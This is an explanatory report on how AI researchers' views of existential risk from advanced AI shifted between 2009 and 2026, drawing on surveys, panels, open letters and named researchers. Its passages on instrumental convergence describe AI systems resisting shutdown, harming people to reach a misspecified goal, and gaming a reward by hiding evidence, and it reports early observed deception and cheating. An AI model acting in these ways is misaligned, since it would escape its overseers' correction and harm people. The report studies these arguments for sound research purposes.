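# How academics' responses to arguments about advanced AI risk have changed since the mid-2010s

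## The arguments, and what counts as a change of attitude

Since at least 2008, a few researchers have argued that advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, could cause a catastrophe. At worst, this would be human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. The danger of either is usually called existential risk. In the mid-2010s, most university AI researchers who heard the idea dismissed it or changed the subject. By the early 2020s, many treated it as a legitimate research problem, though few considered it their top concern or changed their own work.

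In this report, "academics" means students, PhD students, postdocs and professors, most of them in AI. Little of the evidence covers them alone. The largest source is the AI Impacts survey, run by the research group of that name, which goes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, whoever employs them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 such people from October 2023. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or something comparable, so combining the two groups seems to have distorted the results little. Including people who already work on AI safety distorts results more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, and asked how far they agreed,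 on a scale from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Academics averaged 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57, while the safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, averaged 1.57.

### Three arguments

An AI system pursues the objective that its programming or training gave it, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. This creates what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what its designers intend rather than what they literally specified or accidentally trained it to pursue. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the problem to the old stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Survey designers later borrowed his description of the problem.

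The fairy tale illustrates a point about optimisation. Suppose the state of the world depends on n variables and the objective includes only k of them. A system that maximises the objective will often push the other n − k variables to extreme values, because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any loss in something the objective leaves out. In a later example from Russell, quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its objective includes speed but not the health of the test subjects, so it gives tumours to every living person in order to run its trials sooner. Much smaller versions of this problem have occurred. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head.

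A wrong objective would matter less if people could always switch the system off and try again. Instrumental convergence is the argument that they might not be able to, because systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented it at a conference in 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) reasoned that a robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play once it is switched off. This reasoning doesn't assume a survival instinct or a fear of death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then generalized the argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some means raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad doubts this last step, since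 an agent can find power useful without seeking it at any cost.

In 2014, Russell combined two premises in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017). The first is that a system's goals may not match human values. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. Together they describe a machine with the wrong goal and a reason to resist correction, which is a much more serious problem than either premise describes alone.

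The argument about misuse, meaning harm that people cause on purpose with AI, needs neither premise, because the system may do exactly what its user wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control. One of its examples of malicious use is biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

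Some people who accept the danger of misuse think the other two arguments distract from it. Russell's 2014 piece contributed to a discussion of an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who held roughly this view. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined cheap printable drones that kill people. He thought it would make no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, since society would have to deal with the drones either way. An academic who agrees with him can be very worried about AI and still regard the alignment problem as a fantasy. A questionnaire that mentions only "risks from AI" will not detect this combination of views.

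### Six ways of taking the risk seriously

Even where everyone has the same argument in mind, "taking AI risk seriously" can mean at least six things:

1. Having heard of the argument, as opposed to the film version with rebellious robots.
2. Thinking the argument valid, in the everyday sense that it points at a real problem.
3. Giving catastrophe a certain probability.
4. Wanting more AI safety research, which is research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than at raising their capabilities.
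5. Ranking the risk above other worries, whether about AI or about anything else.
6. Changing one's own work.

People can reach a later item on the list without passing through the earlier ones. Only 21% of Field's respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard it or had only heard of it. Yet 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Other people hear the argument in full and reject it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled members of his early audiences standing up, red in the face, to shout that "economics doesn't describe intelligence".

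Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. His data support this weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to read the literature.

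Accepting an argument for AI risk is also separate from thinking catastrophe likely. Someone who accepts Russell's argument completely may still put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand because they expect engineers to solve the problem in time, while someone who rejects it may say 5% because of misuse. People's probability estimates also do not determine what they want done about the risk. Among respondents to the AI Impacts survey, the share who thought that society should give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%.

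That rise doesn't necessarily reflect concern about extinction, because Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly. Their examples ranged from making machine learning easier for people to interpret to policy research on spreading the benefits of AI. They also asked about priority relative to the current level, so a person whose views never changed might answer "more" when the field was tiny and "about the same" once it had grown. Growth in safety research should therefore lower the share answering "more", which makes a rise somewhat stronger evidence of changed attitudes than it first appears.

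Respondents give nothing up by saying they want more research, so the last two items on the list are harder tests. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, a catastrophe from a powerful system with the wrong goals came seventh, behind misinformation, inequality and biased systems among others. Most respondents also rated Russell's problem as at least very important, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. These views are consistent, since a researcher may think a problem is important but believe that it is too early to work on it, or that other people have the right skills. A PhD student can also join a safety project because it had a funded place, without having a strong opinion about catastrophe.

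Some of Field's respondents had mixed attitudes. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, because the two figures add up to 119%. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

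An invented professor may make this easier to picture. Anna Weber works on computer vision and has held her chair since 2010.

| | Weber in 2015 | Weber in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of the argument | Only from newspaper headlines | Yes, from a student's talk on Russell |
| Thinks it valid | No | Yes for the alignment problem, doubtful about instrumental convergence |
| Probability of catastrophe | "Basically zero" | 5% |
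| Wants more safety research | No opinion | Yes |
| Ranks it above other worries | No | No, misinformation comes first |
| Has changed her own work | No | No |

A survey about research priorities would count Weber as a convert. A search of her publications would show no change, and a colleague who heard her complain about misinformation over lunch might report that she does not take existential risk seriously at all. All three would be accurate about what they measured. Much of the disagreement over how far academics' attitudes have changed comes from measuring different things in this way.

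### Three ways to misread a survey

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part in their survey. Suppose that 70% of respondents to a survey with that response rate want more safety research. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 10.5%, if all the non-respondents disagree, to 95.5%, if they all agree. Nobody expects either extreme, but ruling them out requires something other than a large sample.

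Grace and colleagues tried to limit and measure non-response bias. They offered $50 for taking part, described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted. The survey therefore over-represents academics and under-represents highly cited authors. This comparison covers only traits that are publicly recorded, so it can't show whether people worried about AI were more likely to answer. Field, whose survey had a response rate of about 10%, acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

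A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in what year machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and asked the other half how probable this was by certain fixed years. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but the 50% date came out 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. A gap of that size between two surveys would look like a dramatic change of opinion, so comparisons over time are safest where the wording stayed the same.

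Cohort replacement is a change in a group's average view caused by a change in its membership. In a group of 100 professors, 20 might worry about advanced AI. If 30 of the unworried ones retire and 20 of their 30 successors are worried, the worried share doubles to 40% without anyone changing their mind. AI research is especially open to this effect because it has so many newcomers. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey had spent only five years in their main area of AI, so much of the 2023 sample had probably not yet entered the field in 2016. The organisers also invite a new set of recent authors each time, and only a survey that returned to the same people could separate persuasion from turnover.

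## Public statements by academics, 2009 to 2026

Public statements cover more years than the AI Impacts survey and come from named people. In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society. He asked a panel of leading researchers to consider where AI might lead in the long run. The panel's page on the AAAI website lists 25 members, including the two chairs, and a charge that included responding to fears about losing control of intelligent machines. Many of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

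### Reassurance from Asilomar

According to the chairs' summary, published that August as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panellists doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". But they agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The group that studied these questions also recommended outreach to explain to people outside the field why scientists felt comfortable and to draw attention back to shorter-term problems.

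The academics were more worried about misuse. A second group discussed how criminals and hostile governments might put machine learning into malware that would study its victims and then act in secret. The group knew of no cases so far and wanted research on defences before any occurred.

The panel was reassured partly because AI was progressing slowly. Horvitz and Selman pointed out that the biologists of 1975 urgently needed to deal with a technique that already worked, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. They traced public anxiety to novels, films and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. In their summary, they did not mention Omohundro's argument, made a year earlier, about machines that resist being switched off. The scepticism of 2009 was therefore partly about a different claim, and it is hard to know how the same people would have responded to the argument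 that became important later.

Selman, one of the panel's chairs, looked back on it about five years later in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel's members had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist, but said that sentiment had since shifted "among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed the shift partly to computers starting to see and hear after fifty years of trying, which meant that decades of work on planning and reasoning could finally connect to the world. He also noted that companies were investing on a scale the field had never seen.

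Selman's slides give only one man's impression, and the phrase "good fraction" is vague. But he had helped write the reassuring summary, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how far opinion had moved away from it. He also wrote that although more researchers thought human-level AI was approaching, they had not agreed on how to respond.

### *Superintelligence*, Mars and the 2015 letter

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a general audience. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, noted that it was a bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. The public debate that followed often featured celebrities. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), an account of an event at a Washington think tank, begins with the worries of Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking, none of whom did AI research. Russell was the main senior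 AI professor to voice similar worries. The prominence of people from outside the field probably made the idea easier to dismiss, since a computer scientist could treat it as a mistake by famous non-specialists.

Advocates of safety research often corrected misreadings of their views. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them said they did not expect human-level machines within the next two decades. Their forecasts were later than those of typical AI scientists. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades, and they compared the problem to managing climate change. They also denied that the worry was about machines "waking up" and turning hostile.

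The best-known dismissal came a few months later from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who taught at Stanford and had been at Asilomar in 2009. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implies that the risk could become real one day, though people often quote it as a denial. Ng's point was that nobody can do useful work on overpopulation on Mars before anyone has landed there. A person could accept everything in Russell's argument and still agree with Ng about the timing, as long as advanced AI seemed far off.

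In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter on research priorities. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, but a longer accompanying document discussed loss of control, along with unemployment, autonomous weapons and software verification. A person concerned only with a narrower problem, such as the safety of self-driving cars, could sign the letter without misrepresenting their views.

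The letter's breadth makes it weak evidence of what its signatories thought about existential risk. Eight years later, Hinton and Bengio were warning of extinction and LeCun was mocking the idea, and both positions were consistent with what they had signed. But people who worked on AI safety could now cite the letter to show that the most respected researchers in machine learning thought research on keeping AI beneficial was worth doing.

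### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had been a member of the 2009 panel, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had polled fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society honours for long records of important work. He asked them one question, which was when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

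AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%:

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows did not see superintelligence as a threat worth worrying about now.

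Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "in more than 25 years", so Etzioni's argument counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as someone who saw no threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about timing. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough", so a distant date did not refute him. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They suggested that his headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

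Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey by Bostrom that, unlike Etzioni's poll, covered outcomes. It went to the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 29 who replied, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence about danger than Etzioni's poll, but it is limited because so few researchers replied. "On balance bad" also covers many outcomes far short of catastrophe, such as lasting mass unemployment.

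They ended with a story from physics that the title of Russell's 2014 essay alludes to. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is feasible, but not that experts usually are. A sceptic could answer with a long list of predicted breakthroughs that never happened.

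Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he, Dafoe and Russell agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but that they differed on "details" and "intricacies". He did not defend the inference that advanced AI is not dangerous because it is far off.

Dafoe and Russell were right about that step, but the poll's bottom row still contains some information about risk. Anyone who thinks that people will never build superintelligence has to think that it poses no danger, so at least 20 of the 80 fellows rejected Bostrom's scenario. The poll doesn't indicate whether the other 60 rejected it. It also shows how many senior researchers thought superintelligence was far in the future. Some of the most prominent changes of mind a few years later involved giving up this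 belief.

In 2016, a distinguished scientist compared the leading author on existential risk to Trump in a remark to a journalist-minded colleague, who thought it fit to print. Researchers may have been harsher in private, and David Krueger, then a graduate student in Montreal, has written down what he remembers of those conversations.

### One institution at three dates

Etzioni also co-wrote another statement that month, a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that grew out of the 2009 panel (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). The plan was for a group of experts to assess the state of AI about every five years for at least a century. The reports so far, from 2016, 2021 and 2026, are the closest thing to a repeated statement by one academic body.

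In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". According to a later GeekWire article, the panel also warned that fear of AI could get in the way of making it safe and reliable. In a news article reposted by the website gotcha!, Russell agreed with the sentence about an imminent threat but wondered whether the outlook was too optimistic. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought the panel had been too quick to dismiss unforeseen technological shifts. Russell had never claimed that the threat was imminent, so he and the panel could endorse the same sentence while disagreeing about whether anyone should work on the problem.

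The panel's task also left little room for long-term risk. Its members had to look 15 years ahead at daily life in North American cities, in areas such as transport and healthcare, as Grosz and Stone explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The panel members deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. One message Grosz and Stone singled out was that "poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake". Like the advice from Asilomar, this was partly about managing public opinion, so neither document is a neutral record of what researchers privately thought. Grosz and Stone also sharply distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which they wrote "remains science fiction".

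By 2021 the project had adopted a list of standing questions for future panels to answer again. AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), which answers one of them, begins with the prospect of "losing meaningful control" over AI systems, which the panel called more concerning as the systems grew more capable. The next sentence mentions research on making AI less dependent on objectives that people can easily misspecify, and cites a progress report from Russell's centre at Berkeley. Loss of control had become respectable enough to come first, but the panel gave it only about two sentences. The rest of the answer covers what the panel called the "many other important and subtler dangers at present": biased sentencing and hiring software, disinformation, faulty medical algorithms and the belief that AI can fix every social problem.

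The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main takeaways. The tenth is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that existing ethical concerns need more attention. Another identifies cybersecurity as an area where people might abuse powerful AI systems and where the systems themselves might cause real harm. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, as saying that in five years general-purpose AI had "gone from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". Eight years earlier, Grosz and Stone had placed the same technology in the realm of science fiction.

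| | 2016 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel had to do | Foresee city life in 2030 | Answer standing questions, one on dangers | Answer the standing questions again |
| Long-term risk | No "imminent threat" | Loss of control "more concerning", in brief | Risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are emerging |
| What it stressed instead | Benefits, trust, ill-informed regulation | Bias, disinformation, medical errors | Cost, concentration of power, military use, cybersecurity |
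| Size of panel | 17 | 17 | 12 |

The trend is clear, but persuasion is only one possible explanation, because the members also changed almost completely. Five of the 17 people on the 2016 panel, including Etzioni and the chair, Peter Stone, had also been on the 2009 AAAI panel. Only one of the 17, the roboticist Julie Shah, returned in 2021, when the panel also included philosophers and scholars of law and politics. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, took part in both 2021 and 2026. This resembles cohort replacement on a small scale, but a committee chose the new members.

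A fairly small circle of senior researchers produced the 2009 panel, the 2016 AI100 report and Etzioni's poll, and Etzioni took part in all three, so they are not three separate signs that the field was unworried. The poll did at least record the views of people outside that circle. The comparison between 2021 and 2026 is the cleanest because the questions stayed the same. Over those five years, the panel went from treating the danger as something to watch to thinking it had begun.

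### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Academics writing as individuals can explain what changed their minds without needing a committee to agree on the wording. The most influential explanations came from Hinton and Bengio in 2023.

Hinton was already pessimistic about AI in 2015. He told the *New Yorker* that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and that he was among those who were hopeless about it, mainly because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He accepted the argument about misuse but thought the technology was distant enough that he could continue his work.

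In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, where he had worked alongside his post at the University of Toronto, so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. In other interviews that month he explained that he had spent decades trying to make neural networks learn more like brains, on the assumption that brains learned better. He came to doubt that because GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, held far more knowledge than any single person with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

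Hinton had also come to think that digital systems have an advantage over people in sharing knowledge. If 10,000 identical copies of a model each learn a different subject, they can pool the changes to their connections, so that each copy gains what the others have learned. People can share knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing. This advantage, together with instrumental convergence, made him fear that AI systems would outlearn people and seek control. In December 2024, shortly after receiving the Nobel Prize in Physics, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

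Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, described a similar change of mind in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. He said that he and others had thought human-level AI was "decades or even centuries away" but that he now considered a few years or a couple of decades possible. He revised his estimate because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. On his blog, he argued that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in principle for computers too. He wrote that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could read faster, remember more and copy itself. Such a system could be dangerous, he argued, if it pursued its own goals and those goals did not include human well-being.

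None of these steps was new in 2023. Bengio had known of the argument for years, and he has said that he failed to take it seriously partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. He told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. This explanation is more awkward for him than saying that new evidence changed his mind, which makes it more credible. It also suggests that other researchers may have had the same motive for ignoring the argument, though Bengio could only speak for himself.

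Bengio went on to change his work, founding LawZero in 2025, a non-profit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in 2023. At the launch of its second edition in February 2026, he said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that "a number of concerns" had been "only theoretical until this year". The examples were early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to tell what circumstances it is operating in. By then he was arguing from observed behaviour as well as from forecasts.

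LeCun, a professor at New York University who led AI research at Meta for over a decade, looked at much the same technology and kept his view. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They said that evolution gave social animals this desire because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Russell replied online that instrumental convergence requires no such desire. LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective and would have to be extraordinarily foolish not to.

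In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that warnings about existential risk were "complete B.S." He also thought researchers should have some idea of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat" before worrying about controlling a superhuman one. This argument has become less convincing, since the AI100 panel of 2026 found that AI was already transforming mathematics and software development, fields people had believed were beyond it. His argument about motives is unaffected, because it does not depend on what AI can do.

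Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who was on the 2021 AI100 panel, took his side against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in June 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had been at Asilomar in 2009, criticised the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, went further, describing the existential-risk thesis as mainly an ideological distraction and today's models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts".

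The three Turing laureates are a poor sample, but the pattern in their reasons is useful. Hinton and Bengio stopped believing that advanced AI was far away; neither reported finding a flaw in the old arguments against worrying. Dafoe and Russell were right in 2016 that a technology isn't safe just because it is far off, but many researchers seem to have treated the distance as reason enough not to think about it.

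### Letters and signatures, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which called on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Bengio and Russell. In April, 19 current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published a separate letter. They warned of errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and called for more research. They did not mention extinction, but their tone was very different from their society's advice in 2009 to spread the word that scientists felt comfortable.

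In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said it was kept short so that people who disagreed about solutions could still sign. About 350 people signed at first. Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list, and Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The organisers labelled some signatories as AI scientists and the rest as other notable figures. The AI scientists included company researchers as well as professors, so their number is not a count of academics.

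The demands in later statements were stronger. In September 2025, over 200 public figures, again including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Its more than 800 initial signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The number of signatures on such statements reflects how far a campaign reached more than what academics in general think. The same few professors also signed every statement, so adding the lists together would count them several times.

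Unlike signatories to a public statement, contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* did not have to agree with a slogan. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues concluded that general-purpose AI had become much more capable over the previous year, especially in scientific reasoning and autonomous tasks. They reported no consensus on loss of control, the danger that most divided academics. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, some experts considered it implausible and others thought it likely enough to take seriously. The Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that the debate was still heated that September, after several executives had endorsed slowing down for safety reasons.

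Concern about advanced AI risk had become respectable. In 2009, a panel of eminent researchers treated loss of control as a public misunderstanding, and in 2016 a fellow of their society compared the leading proponent of the concern to Trump. After May 2023, a PhD student who raised the subject could cite the support of two of the three people who had won the Turing Award for deep learning. Support from a few very prominent researchers is enough to make a position safe to state in a seminar or a grant application, regardless of how many other professors agree.

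The same lists don't show how common the view is. Even if all 350 people who first signed the extinction statement were among the roughly 18,500 researchers whom the AI Impacts survey contacted later that year, they would have made up only about 2% of that group. The other 98% might have disagreed, never seen the statement, or agreed but disliked signing things. Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, and he explained that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked for one. His missing name did not signal disagreement, and within weeks he became the best-known voice of concern.

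Signatures can also overstate concern about AI risk. The pause letter briefly carried false signatures, including one in LeCun's name, and he announced that he had not signed and disagreed with its premise. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, later asked early signatories for their reasons and found that many were not worried about extinction. Some wanted to slow competition between companies or start a public discussion.

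*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Non-response bias may have inflated that share, but an open letter could not have provided one because, unlike a survey, it doesn't record the people who disagree.

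## Repeated surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The AI Impacts survey is the main attempt to track changes in AI researchers' opinions by repeating the same questions. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the survey's methods, that the 2024 results were "coming soon". AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by January 2026, so the published trend ends in October 2023.

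### Who gets which questions

The organisers list everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, look for their email addresses and write to them individually. In the first two rounds, the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added a third machine-learning conference (ICLR), two conferences on AI in general (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They began with about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 round had 738 respondents (a 17% response rate). It was smaller partly because the organisers shared their list of addresses with another survey and could write to only half of the authors.

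A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later University College London survey, which recruited AI researchers in a similar way, had a response rate of 4%. In 2023 the organisers first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders.

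Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which lets the organisers cover more topics and compare different wordings. Everyone gets one question about long-run outcomes. For this question, the organisers ask respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than matching people in most cognitive work. Respondents then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

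Later in the survey, each person gets one of three more direct questions about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asks about AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third about AI advances within the next 100 years. In 2023, about 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. Only 655 answered the 100-year version, mainly because most people were asked one of the other two.

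### What changed and what did not

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those in the two earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues report these results, with a dash where they give no figure:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
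| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Give an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Call Russell's problem at least "very important" | Lower than in 2022 | Higher than in 2016 | 54% |
| Blame concerns about AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstanding | – | 59% | 55% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

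The clearest change is in support for safety research. Whether chance could explain it depends partly on how many people answered, which was 167 in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. The standard error of a share p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far chance in the choice of respondents would typically move the share. It is 3.9 percentage points for 2016, 2.9 for 2022 and 1.3 for 2023. The standard error of the difference between two years is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 4.8 points for 2016 to 2022 and 3.1 points for 2022 to 2023.

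The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is therefore about four standard errors. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 0.01% of the time. The later 2-point rise is only 0.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. So support grew a lot between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but the data are too imprecise to show whether it grew over the following year.

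The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues summarise, asked about the same five outcomes and received responses from 524 of the 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors contacted. The median for an extremely good outcome was still 20%, so the drop probably came after 2019.

The median for an extremely bad outcome looks less stable, because it was 2% in the same survey. Either worry dipped and recovered, or the result depends more on survey details than three identical figures from AI Impacts would suggest. The second explanation seems more likely to me, given how the median behaves, but neither is certain.

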